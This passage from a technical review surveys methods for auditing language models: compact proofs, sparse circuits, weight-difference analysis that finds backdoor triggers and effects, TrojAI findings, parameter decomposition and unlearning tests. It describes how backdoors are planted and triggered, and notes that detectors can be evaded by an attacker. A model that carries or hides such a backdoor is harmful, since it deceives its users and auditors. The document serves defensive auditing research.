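The shortest proofs lose so much because errors that are small in practice can be large in the worst case if they are left unexplained. The attention scores in these models come from multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues split each matrix into its dominant patterns and a remainder that looked like noise. In the model they examined most closely, they multiplied out the four remainders and found that together these change the difference between two attention scores by less than 1.85. This is small compared with the change of about 7 in the score from one number to the next.

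But a short proof has to avoid multiplying out the matrices, because that step takes the most computation. Instead, one can calculate the most that each remainder can stretch its input and multiply the four results. This gives a limit of 43, equivalent to a difference of six between two numbers. A version that takes less computation gives 2,732, which is useless. The actual noise is the same in every case, but these methods can't rule out that the four remainders reinforce one another. A better method lowered the limit to 5.67 without the full multiplication, but finding it took human ingenuity.

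Depth makes the problem worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a rule for how a limit on the error grows from one layer to the next:

new limit = K × old limit + error added by this layer

Here K is the largest factor by which a layer can multiply a difference in its input. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.01, the upper limit on the total error after 20 layers is 0.01 × (2²⁰ − 1), or about 10,500. In a real network many of these errors may shrink or cancel out, but a proof can rely on that only if someone can show why it happens.

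Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical effect of the errors instead of the worst case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) pursues a similar idea for networks with random weights. Trained networks and networks whose weights an adversary has chosen remain open problems, and both probably require information about how the weights were produced. A model with a planted trigger is an adversarial case, and an auditor who receives only the finished weights doesn't have that information.

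### How far the proofs have scaled

Compact proofs have helped to settle the dispute, mentioned earlier, between two teams that proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same task, combining two rearrangements of five objects into one. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) reconciled the two explanations in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, but could not get a useful guarantee from either. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, and the check took about a third as long as running every input.

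For about half of the networks, however, the guarantee was close to zero. Wu and colleagues looked more closely and found that many of these networks departed from the new explanation, for example by leaving out some of the neurons it required, so the failed proofs had exposed a real gap between the explanation and the networks. Interventions were less informative here. When Wu and colleagues repeated one of the earlier teams' interventions on a network that could not be using that team's mechanism, the results still pointed the same way as before. They add that a weak guarantee isn't strong evidence against an explanation, because the proof may simply be clumsy.

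*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains a network that does clock-face arithmetic. Running a network with w weights on all n inputs takes about n × w operations. In the ideal case the paper describes, a good explanation reduces this to about n + w. With 10,000 inputs and 100,000 weights, that is 110,000 operations instead of a billion.

All these networks are tiny, and researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each kind of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how, in principle, to derive the proof automatically from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but describes several layers with one list of features. In tests on small story-writing models, the method gave useful guarantees for single layers of neurons but none for a whole model. Part of the error arises when several features act on the same neuron. Training the crosscoder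 to avoid this raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, but made the crosscoder's reconstructions about 20% worse.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to prove the more modest claim that a feature list stays close to the model when somebody rewords a sentence. In their example, a request about growing a pathogen activates features for microbial culture. After a synonym replaces one word, the strongest features are about workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would let the request through. In one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Ladner and Althoff could prove that only two or three of the 20 strongest features survive every rewording with synonyms. Retraining the autoencoder reduced the largest error they could not rule out by about 90%, but hardly increased the number of surviving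 features.

Some of this instability may come from the model itself. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction after 21% of the single-word replacements, so a faithful list of its features would have to change too. Ladner and Althoff also checked one layer at a time, because current methods can't yet follow a set of reworded sentences through a full language model.

### Smaller circuits, and models built to have them

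Without a proof for the whole model, researchers usually make an explanation readable by leaving things out. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, pruned their circuits by hand, and each circuit still explained only one prompt.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the model instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when they froze every other part of the model at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

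One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit for this task has 12 nodes (mostly neurons and the channels that carry information between layers) and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double ones, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the text. A person can check every connection, but Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, even though they had picked tasks that looked simple.

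Another circuit shows that a small explanation can predict failures. The model closes one bracket or two depending on the average of a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. If this is right, a long list should dilute the signal and lead the model to close too few brackets. Long lists did cause this error, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

A small circuit leaves out whatever its parts do outside the task. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses only 9 of them. Someone who has checked the circuit knows how the model closes quotations in this task, but not what the other 32 connections are for. Sparse models also perform worse than ordinary models of the same size and need much more compute to train and run. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond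 tens of millions of nonzero weights, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They have also trained sparse models to imitate existing models layer by layer. The results are preliminary, and an auditor would also have to check that the imitation is accurate.

### Counting an explanation in bits

Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three ways to measure how simple an explanation is: the number of things it mentions, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so picking one item out of 1,024 takes 10 bits.

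Gauderis and colleagues use bits to weigh size against accuracy:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections

The corrections are what someone would have to add to the explanation to recover exactly what the model does. A vague explanation is short but needs many corrections. Extra detail is worth having if it shortens the corrections by more than it lengthens the explanation.

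This can go badly wrong when an exception is rare. Suppose a model refuses every request for weapon instructions unless the prompt contains a certain phrase of eight tokens. An auditor has a record of 2²⁰ such requests, about a million, and the phrase occurs in three of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it takes about 16.6 bits to specify one token and 133 bits to specify the phrase. It takes 20 bits to point to one request in the record. Leaving aside what the two explanations have in common, their lengths are:

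| Explanation | Exception | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses unless the phrase is present | 133 bits | 0 bits | 133 bits |
| The model always refuses | 0 bits | 3 × 20 = 60 bits | 60 bits |

"The model always refuses" is 73 bits shorter than the true rule, even counting the corrections it needs, and is right about 99.9997% of the record. The true rule would be shorter only if the phrase occurred at least seven times. From the corrections, an auditor can see that the model answered three requests, but not what the requests had in common. An auditor who discards the corrections as negligible loses the only dangerous case. If the phrase never occurs, the wrong explanation fits the record without any corrections.

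Gauderis and colleagues minimise the total but also limit the error, and they let the user decide on which inputs errors count. An auditor could therefore require complete accuracy on requests about weapons, which would keep the three known exceptions but would not help with a phrase that is missing from the record. Their strictest standard, which requires the explanation to match every component of the model, might do better. If one component does little except recognise the phrase, an auditor who tests that component on inputs that activate it would find that an explanation without the phrase describes it badly.

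### AI readers and proof checkers

One reply is that explanations need not be small enough for people, because AI systems can read far more. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this on single weights, including those of one of OpenAI's sparse models:

1. They set a weight to zero and found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most.
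2. A language model read these passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, each as a short piece of Python code. One might be "when the previous word is a verb of speaking".
3. They switched the weight off everywhere except where the rule applied. A good rule should preserve at least 75% of the weight's effect on prediction error, and applying the rule in reverse should preserve no more than 25%.
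4. They repeated the test on ten samples of new text.

In OpenAI's sparse model, 37.3% of the sampled nonzero weights had a rule that passed on the original text, but only 15.0% had one that held up reliably on new text. In Pythia-70m, a small ordinary model, the share fell from 12.0% to 0.4%. Many of the rules the language model wrote therefore fitted the passages it had read and little else. The test was mechanical, so people could check the rules without trusting the language model. But the test covers only ordinary text, so a rule can pass even if the weight also does something else in response to a rare trigger.

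It is riskier to let an AI system read a million descriptions and report that none of them is dangerous. People would then have to check that system instead of the model being described. They could plant dangerous descriptions and count how many it finds, but the real danger may not resemble the planted ones, which is also the weakness of tests that use planted goals.

Compact proofs could allow an AI system that nobody trusts to write the explanation. Wu and colleagues designed their check so that the guarantee is valid even if the explanation is false. A wrong explanation leads to a weak guarantee or none, but never to one that is too high, so even a deceptive system could do no worse than waste the auditor's time. Using AI this way would also reduce the need for people to write each proof by hand, though it would not by itself stop errors from adding up.

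Even a proof far too long for a person to read can be checked if a simple program can verify each step. In Gross and colleagues' work, a person can read the general argument, while a computer carries out the millions of operations for a particular model. But people still have to understand what the proof establishes, which for these models is that accuracy is at least a certain figure when all inputs are equally likely. Somebody who overlooked the condition about inputs might rely on the figure for a use in which near ties are common. The general argument also assumes exact numbers, whereas computers round them, and Gross and colleagues leave that gap for later work.

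The claim "This model does not deceive its users" is much harder to state precisely. A formal version would have to define what counts as the model's belief, which outputs would mislead a user, and what it means for the model to intend to mislead. A proof checker would accept a correct proof even if these definitions were bad. Machine checking therefore spares people most of the reading, but they still have to judge the definitions, which philosophers and interpretability researchers still disagree about.

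### Behaviour with no short description

Some behaviour may have no short explanation. The invented model with four features has 16 possible inputs, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible rules for when it acts harmfully. Only 1,023 descriptions are shorter than 10 bits, so at least 98% of these rules need 10 bits or more in any language. With 20 features there are about a million inputs, and nearly all possible rules take about a million bits to write down, with rare exceptions such as "three or more are on".

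This argument covers all possible rules, but training doesn't pick one at random. A model's weights already describe its behaviour, often fairly briefly. A complete table of answers for the four-number task would take about 100 million bits. The model's 8,320 weights take about 266,000 bits at 32 bits each, and the sentence that explains them is shorter still, though less exact.

Language models probably compress less well because they store many facts that don't follow from one another. No general principle will yield the capital of every country, so an explanation of how a model answers questions about capitals has to include the list or refer to one. States that no single part of the model carries might also be hard to explain briefly. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why the noise in a network doesn't build up from layer to layer. The only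 way to find out whether it does may be to do the multiplication.

Some safety claims can be proved without describing everything a model does. If a developer adds a final step that sets a token's probability to zero, anyone can prove in one line that the system never writes that token, even if nobody understands the rest of the model. The proof is short because the property depends only on that step. No comparable step is available for ruling out deception, because whether an answer is deceptive depends on what the model has computed about the world and its listener. A proof that the model never deceives would therefore have to deal with much more of the model.

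## Can weights show what activations cannot?

Compact proofs start from a model's weights, so they can cover inputs that nobody has run. Feature lists, probes and most circuits start from activations, which exist only for inputs that somebody has run, so rare triggers are hard to find with these methods.

Suppose a trigger occurs in one prompt per million, and an auditor records a model's activations on a million random prompts. The chance that none of them contains the trigger is

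(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

If a trigger phrase occurs in one prompt per million, a sample of three million prompts has about a 5% chance of missing it. But if an attacker has chosen a phrase that occurs in one prompt per billion, a sample of a million prompts will miss it 99.9% of the time. An auditor who does record a triggered prompt still has to notice it among the others.

The weights are the same for every input, so whatever makes the model respond to the trigger is already in them. It may still be hard to find or recognise.

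### Features of the activations and features of the model

Activations can also mislead an auditor on familiar inputs. They are transformed versions of the input, so they carry patterns from the data that the model never uses. An auditor who studies only activations may describe those patterns instead of the model's computation.

Suppose one layer of a model represents four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Later layers read colour and shape separately, so one part of the model responds to anything red and another to anything round. The model's own features are then individual colours and shapes, and each object activates two of them. A sparse autoencoder is trained to use few features at once. If it can learn four, it will do better with "red square", "blue circle" and so on, because each object then needs only one. These features reconstruct the activations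 perfectly and are easy to label, but none of them represents "red" alone. The activations at this layer can't show which description is right, because that depends on how later layers use them.

Suppose a model behaves differently whenever the user is a regulator. The feature list might contain "regulator asking about emissions" and "regulator asking about tax", but no general feature for regulators. An auditor reading the list could miss that the behaviour depends on whether the user is a regulator.

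There may be no single right list of a model's features. A model could store a thousand animals as combinations of fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. The part that recalls facts about elephants would read the direction for elephants, while the part that warns people with allergies would read the direction for furriness. Listing the animals makes the elephant circuit look simple but gives the allergy circuit a thousand small connections, while listing the attributes makes the allergy circuit look simple but gives the elephant circuit fifty connections.

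This is an argument for starting from the weights, which determine what each part of the model reads. However, weights can't be interpreted without knowing what inputs they act on. Someone who knew all the weights of a classifier that separates A from B, but not what A and B were, could not say whether it was safe, because the same weights might be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. Language models partly avoid this problem because their first and last layers connect internal directions to particular words. Several of the methods below use that connection to describe a weight change in words without running any text through the suspect model.

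### Subtracting the old weights from the new

A large model has billions of weights, but an auditor may only need to read the ones that changed during fine-tuning. Many organisations fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. An attacker can use this stage to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a trigger activates. If the auditor has the weights from before and after fine-tuning, subtracting the first set from the second gives the exact change to each weight.

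Suppose a weight matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) before fine-tuning, and (1, 3) and (0, 1) afterwards. The difference, ΔW, has the rows (0, 3) and (0, 0). On the activations (5, 0), both versions give the same output. On (0, 2), the fine-tuned version adds (6, 0) to the original output. The fine-tuned matrix adds three times the second activation to the first output, and one can see this from ΔW even if the second activation was zero on every input anyone has tried.

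A real difference has millions of entries. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, rewrites it as a sum of simple terms:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term reads the activations along a direction v and writes along a direction u, with strength σ. The example has one term, with v = (0, 1), u = (1, 0) and σ = 3. The terms with the largest σ give the main directions of the change.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses these directions to flag unusual inputs. The method takes the 20 main directions of change from each of two matrices in every layer. It then runs the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and records the highest and lowest similarity between the model's activations and each direction. It flags a new input if the similarity for any direction falls outside the recorded range, then widens that range to include the new value.

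False alarms become rare as the number of ordinary inputs grows. If n ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the latest one has a 1/n chance of setting a new high on a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so after a million inputs the rate is at most about 0.26%.

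Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model, which comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. For eight of them, the alarm caught at least 93% of the triggered conversations and flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. For the ninth, it caught only 67%, a result left out of the paper's headline range of 93% to 100%. That model's trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations. The researchers think this is why the alarm missed so many triggered conversations, and it did much better when they repeated the test with other trigger words.

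In one of the poisoned models, the main directions of the activations separated triggered prompts from the rest when the data used to find them included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only 10. A direction taken from the weight difference separated the two groups without any triggered examples.

The weights provided the direction to watch, but the alarm still depends on activations. It can only go off once somebody uses the trigger, which is good enough for monitoring a deployed model but too late for an auditor deciding whether to release it. Activations also define what counts as normal, as the "2024" case shows.

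Activations are also used to work out what each direction means. To find out what fine-tuning had taught three open chat models, researchers ran a million conversations through each model and had a language model summarise the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring conversations for every direction. The summaries showed that Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 tended to use emoji. A separate test confirmed this, finding that Qwen used them in 50% of replies where they would be appropriate, compared with 26% and 6% for the other two models. But this kind of audit can only find behaviour that occurs in the million conversations, so it still has a 37% chance of missing a trigger that appears in one conversation in a million.

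### Finding the trigger without running the model

In autumn 2026, three papers tried to do without the suspect model's activations altogether. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small models to answer questions about capital cities. If a question began with a certain phrase, such as "Quartz ledger:", the model agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The search for the phrase works as follows:

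1. Run the original model, which the auditor trusts, to find out what each token in the vocabulary looks like when it reaches each early layer. Call the result x.
2. Multiply x by the weight difference and measure the length of the result, |ΔWx|. A long result means that fine-tuning changed how the layer responds to that token.
3. Compute the same score for several harmless fine-tuned versions of the model, and express the suspect's score as the number of standard deviations above their average.
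4. Take each token's highest standardised score across the early layers, and report the top token that looks like a word.

The third step is essential because every fine-tuning changes some tokens more than others. The raw scores of two unrelated harmless models correlated at 0.78. Khilar tried both raw and standardised scores in three cases, and found the trigger in all three, but only with the standardised score.

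For the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, using a procedure Khilar had fixed before running these tests. An auditor can then try the word in prompts, so using the weights shortens a search that would otherwise be almost hopeless.

The 14 out of 14 result may be less impressive than it sounds. Khilar also trained the models on decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but did not change the models' answers. "Ledger" appeared in the trigger and in two decoys, while a decoy word such as "tally" appeared in only one phrase. A score that mainly tracked how often a word appeared in fine-tuning could also rank "ledger" first, unless the harmless models were trained on the same phrases.

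Khilar's own checks show that the score does not locate the backdoor's mechanism. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights the method had read, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the method still identified the trigger of a backdoor that had stopped working. The trace is therefore good evidence of what the model was trained on but weak evidence of what causes its behaviour now. An attacker who knows what the method measures can also defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

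### Finding what the backdoor does

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) looked for the effect of a backdoor instead of its trigger. The test models were versions of Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model, fine-tuned to write code for web requests. When the prompt contained a secret phrase, the backdoored versions wrote code that sent the request to a different address, for example one ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

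A script subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, translates the main changes into words, and prints a one-page summary. For one backdoored model, a line of the summary showed that fine-tuning had made "invalid" more likely where the model was about to write "test". This had not happened in any of 22 harmless models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then read the summary and a short statement of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change, and judged whether the fine-tuning had done anything else that mattered for security.

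It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones. When Bulut deleted the lines that showed the change of address, it flagged none of the 47, but it flagged 41 when the same number of other lines were deleted, so the verdict depended on the relevant evidence. When the statement said that the new address was intended, it flagged only one. Raw weights could not have settled this case, because the same change is an attack in one contract and a requested feature in another.

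Bulut compared this with a check that runs the models but takes little compute. The original and fine-tuned models each read six ordinary tasks with their answers, without the trigger, and a script lists the words to which the fine-tuned model assigns a much higher probability than the original does. The same language model then reads that list.

| What GPT-6 Astra read | Backdoored models flagged | Backdoored adapters flagged | Clean models flagged |
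|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the weight change | 40 of 47 | 0 of 48 | 7 of 320 |
| Comparison of outputs | 46 of 47 | 41 of 48 | 1 of 160 |

An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model without retraining all of it. One half of the weight summary was empty because it describes a layer that the adapters in this test did not change.

The output comparison did at least as well on full models and far better on adapters, without needing the trigger. Even on ordinary prompts, these backdoors made the wrong address a little more likely, though usually not enough for the model to write it. The earlier calculation about rare triggers is therefore too pessimistic for a badly hidden backdoor, since an auditor can notice such side effects. A more careful attacker might be able to remove them, but Bulut did not test this.

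It is also unclear how much the language model contributed. A simple script that looked for unexpected words in web addresses averaged 88.8% correct verdicts, against 92.8% for GPT-6 Astra, and this difference could be due to chance. Neither worked well on backdoors that differed from the one Bulut had designed the page for. GPT-6 Astra caught none of the 12 models that changed a single character of the address, and 2 of the 16 with harmful rules invented by another language model.

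Khilar's method identifies a backdoor's trigger word but not what it does, while Bulut's summary shows the backdoor's effect but cannot show the trigger. Nobody has yet shown that one reading of the weights can reveal both.

### Reading weights with no original to compare

Both methods, like *Watch the Weights*, need the original model, which an outside auditor may not have. Subtraction also removes anything that was already in the original, so it can't find a goal that developed earlier in training. Zhong and Raghunathan tried their alarm on the fine-tuned weights alone. It worked perfectly for some models and was about as accurate as guessing for others.

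Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model with 3 billion weights to read the raw weights of other networks. They first tested whether it could read weights at all by asking it to predict a tiny network's output. When it had to work through several operations in one go, its accuracy stalled at 45%. A classifier that ignored the weights of those operations did just as well, at 45.1%. When ordinary code handled the steps between the multiplications, the model's accuracy rose to 99% on networks it had not seen.

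For the safety test, the researchers trained a reader to answer questions about harmless faults, such as neurons that never fire, in about 4,400 tiny networks. Its training included no backdoors. They then gave it 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks and combined its answers to 13 questions into a suspicion score. The AUROC was 0.93 on one type of backdoor and 0.81 across four types, including some designed to leave only a faint trace. In this mixed test, a hand-built detector scored slightly higher than the reader on the first type (0.93 against 0.89), but much lower on a fainter version (0.45 against 0.77).

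This is encouraging for an auditor who doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect. But the networks had only about 2,000 weights each, and feeding a reader the weights of a real language model would take far too much compute. The reader also raised too many false alarms, flagging 20% of clean networks at the setting that caught 94% of the first type of backdoor. If one model in a hundred had a backdoor, an audit of 10,000 models would produce 94 correct alarms and 1,980 false ones. The rates from Bulut's main test would give about 85 correct alarms and 217 false ones, which is manageable if somebody can check each one.

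### What TrojAI found

These papers all study small models, and a much longer research programme gives reason to doubt that their results will carry over to large ones. From 2020, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a competition called TrojAI to detect backdoors in finished models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes weight analysis as fast and needing little computation. The method worked best on small models when the teams had reference models for comparison. It was much less effective on large, complex models because the statistical trace of a backdoor was too faint to detect.

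Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the backdoor, was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. But it takes far more computation and requires running the model. Khilar cites a similar decline for one detector that reads only the weights of adapters. It separated clean adapters from poisoned ones perfectly in a model with 1.5 billion weights, but scored 0.65 in one with 7 billion.

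Reese and colleagues also found that models develop weaknesses that nobody planted but that work like backdoors. A model might learn to recognise cows partly by the grass they usually stand on, and an attacker could exploit that. An auditor who finds such a pattern in the weights can't tell from the pattern alone whether someone put it there. The programme did not find a way to remove a backdoor and be sure that nothing was left. Theoretical work also shows that, in some cases, someone who constructs a model's weights can hide behaviour that no feasible inspection would find.

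### Splitting all the weights into parts

While subtraction isolates one change, parameter decomposition tries to divide all of a model's weights into parts that correspond to its mechanisms. The parts have to add up to the original weights, each part should be as simple as possible, and the model should need as few parts as possible on any one input. A researcher could then say which parts of the weights produced a given answer, without first choosing a list of features for the activations.

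The first two versions, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition, appeared in 2025 and worked mainly on toy models. The stochastic version splits each weight matrix into pieces of the form uvᵀ, which read along one direction and write along another, like the single term in the example above. A second network estimates each piece's importance on each token, from 0 to 1. Training turns down the less important pieces by random amounts and penalises any change in the model's output.

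*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version that also searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage. A weaker test would accept worthless decompositions. For example, someone could invent a separate set of weights for each text in the data, each giving the right output on its own text, and declare all the other sets unused on that text. This would reproduce every output without revealing anything about how the model works. The stricter test rejects it because switching some of the "unused" sets back on would ruin the output.

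Testing combinations of pieces also exposes backup mechanisms that a researcher can miss when removing one piece at a time, as in the invented model with four features.

The researchers applied their method to a language model with 67 million weights and split its 24 main matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were in regular use. The model needed 205 pieces per token on average. Many had a clear role. One was active where the model was about to write an emoticon, and editing that piece changed which emoticon the model wrote. The researchers chose this case because it looked easy. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

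The decomposition is still only roughly faithful. With just the pieces that the method marks as important, the model performs as well as the original did after about 8% to 12% of its training. Bushnaq criticised sparse autoencoders for similar losses in 2024, though the figure here is for all the decomposed matrices at once and not for a single layer. The worst-case search is more troubling, because it shows that some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces are very important. On a measure where identical predictions score 0, the damage was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness may be too much to ask, because an adversary can exploit random noise in parts that the model hardly uses. That seems reasonable for studying typical behaviour, but it is less reassuring for a claim that a model has no trigger, because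 that claim is about rare cases.

Rare triggers are a problem for this method, as they are for sparse autoencoders, because it learns which pieces matter by running the model on text. If a trigger never appears in that text, nothing in training favors giving its mechanism a separate piece. The researchers also counted a piece as in use only if its average importance exceeded one in a million, so a piece that the model needs on only one token in ten million would count as dead.

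Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that weights alone don't determine the right decomposition, because there are many ways to write a matrix as a sum. They link each term of the sum to a feature of the activations, so that the two switch on together, and train the terms to reproduce the matrix's output instead of the model's final output, which makes the method practical for larger models. They tested it on one matrix in each of three models, the largest with 8 billion weights.

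The researchers measured how coherent their pieces were by showing a language model four passages that activated one piece and one that activated a different piece, and asking it to pick the odd one out. For pieces from a model with 2 billion weights, it succeeded 62% of the time with their method and 20% of the time with the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, which is no better than guessing.

The improvement has drawbacks. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, after finding that it had mixed or harmful effects on their method. Their pieces also depend on a list of features that has to reconstruct the activations, so the problem of the coloured shapes could return. If that list contains "red square" instead of "red", the method may divide the weights the same way.

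### Estimating rare outputs without sampling

An auditor may not need to understand a rare behaviour if they can calculate how often it happens. Sampling is a poor way to do this. With N samples, the estimate of any probability below 1/N is usually zero, and on average it is further off than always guessing zero.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* calculates such probabilities from the weights of simple networks without attention layers. The method starts by describing the inputs mathematically, including their averages, how they vary together, and how far they depart from a bell curve. It then calculates how each layer changes this description, through to the output, without running any inputs. With the same amount of computation, sampling could run about 5,700 inputs, too few to detect events rarer than about one in 5,700. The calculation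 was off by less than 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, or roughly one in 570,000.

The researchers hope eventually to train models against such estimates, so that a model could learn to avoid a disaster that never occurred in training. So far, the good results come from untrained networks with random weights and random inputs. The advantage over sampling also shrinks as networks get deeper. At eight layers, the most detailed version of the calculation did worse than sampling.

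For language models, researchers still rely on sampling, but they can make it more efficient. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) concentrates sampling on partly written texts that seem to be heading towards the rare output, then corrects the final count for this. The method can use the model's activations to measure how close a text is to that output. For one prompt, direct sampling put the chance of the rare output at about 9 in 100,000, and estimates from several versions of the method differed from that figure by 11% to 45%. But the method only estimates what a model will write after a given prompt, so it doesn't help to find the prompt that contains a trigger.

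Even a perfect calculation from the weights would give the probability of a harmful behavior only for an assumed mix of inputs. If the behavior is triggered by a planted phrase that occurs once in a billion ordinary prompts, the calculated risk for those prompts is tiny, but the person who planted the phrase can trigger the behavior by typing it.

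## How could one show that a model lacks dangerous knowledge?

A backdoor needs its own mechanism, which an auditor can hope to find in the weights, but dangerous knowledge may not have one, because a model can use the same knowledge of biology to explain a vaccine or to help with a weapon. The claim that a model lacks dangerous knowledge can also mean four different things, which need different evidence.

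### Four claims about what a model knows

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, take a harmless fact as their example, the founding year of the World Health Organization, which is 1948. A developer who wants a model not to know this could make any of four claims:

- *The model does not say it.* Ordinary conversations are enough to test this, and nobody has to look inside the model.
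- *Nobody can get the model to say it by prompting.* The evidence is still the model's output, but it has to cover people who try hard, for example with jailbreaks or questions in other languages. Failed attacks are only partial support.
- *The information is not in the weights.* A model may store a fact and never bring it up, so outputs and activations can't settle this. The evidence has to be about the weights, and about particular facts.
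- *The model could not quickly relearn it or work it out.* This is a disposition of the model together with whatever a user adds, such as documents, a search tool or further training. A test has to supply those things.

A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can stop outsiders from retraining the model, so the second claim may be enough if the company also controls what users can supply to the model. Anyone who publishes the weights needs the fourth claim, because outsiders can then retrain the model.

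Deeb and Roger define the third claim precisely. Imagine that the true year had been 1949, that the model had learned this in training, and that the developer had then tried to remove it. If removal works, the final weights give no clue as to which year was the true one. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the true answer, θ is the weights after training, U(θ) is the weights after removal, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

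Probes are a poor test of whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge. A popular removal method called RMU disrupts a model's activations when it processes hazardous text. Deeb and Roger note that probes score badly on models treated this way, although jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge.

### Why there may be no dangerous feature to find

*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) describes a search for features related to biological hazards, using the feature labels of a sparse autoencoder for a small Gemma 2 model. The top 20 features had descriptions such as "cellular functions" and "genetics". Any biology student needs these concepts, so finding them in a model is not evidence that the model is dangerous.

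*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) narrows the search by discarding features that are often active on harmless biology and ranking the rest by their activity on hazardous text. This suits someone who wants to disable features without damaging the model. But a dangerous answer may depend mostly on the discarded features. An auditor could then find nothing, as with the invented model whose four features were individually harmless, even though the model contains all the knowledge needed for that answer.

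The same problem affects lists of facts. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out that a model might produce dangerous information from ordinary chemistry, and that removing all school chemistry to prevent this would probably go too far. A model can also learn things that no single document contains. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could state whether the coin was biased, and others trained only on pairs of numbers could state the function connecting them.

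The danger lies in a model's ability to complete a whole task, so an auditor can't go through its facts one by one and mark the dangerous ones. Most published tests still cover separate facts, because these are easier and safer to test. The usual test, WMDP-Bio, uses answers to 1,273 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) notes that guessing gives a score of about 25%.

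### Tests of models trained to forget

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove knowledge from a finished model. According to *K-Bench* (2026), methods that change the weights rest on the assumption that answers to test questions reveal how much knowledge is left. Deeb and Roger devised a stricter test:

1. They collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply an unlearning method to all of them.
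2. They retrain the model on four fifths of the facts.
3. They ask about the remaining fifth. Since the retraining didn't teach these facts, any that return must still have been in the weights.

They tried three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. For facts learned in the original training, the unlearned model's accuracy after the test was at least 88% of the accuracy of a model that had received the same retraining but had never unlearned anything. This ratio includes lucky guesses. If the comparison model scored 60% on questions with four options, the unlearned model would score about 53%. Guessing alone would give 25%, so about 79% of the knowledge would have come back.

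One check used invented birthdays. A model that had never seen them scored at most 31.2% after the retraining, so the retraining taught it very little. When a model had learned the birthdays in a short extra round of training, two of the three methods removed them fairly well, and retraining brought back less than 35% of the accuracy. Developers who test unlearning on facts they have just taught the model may therefore think it works better than it does.

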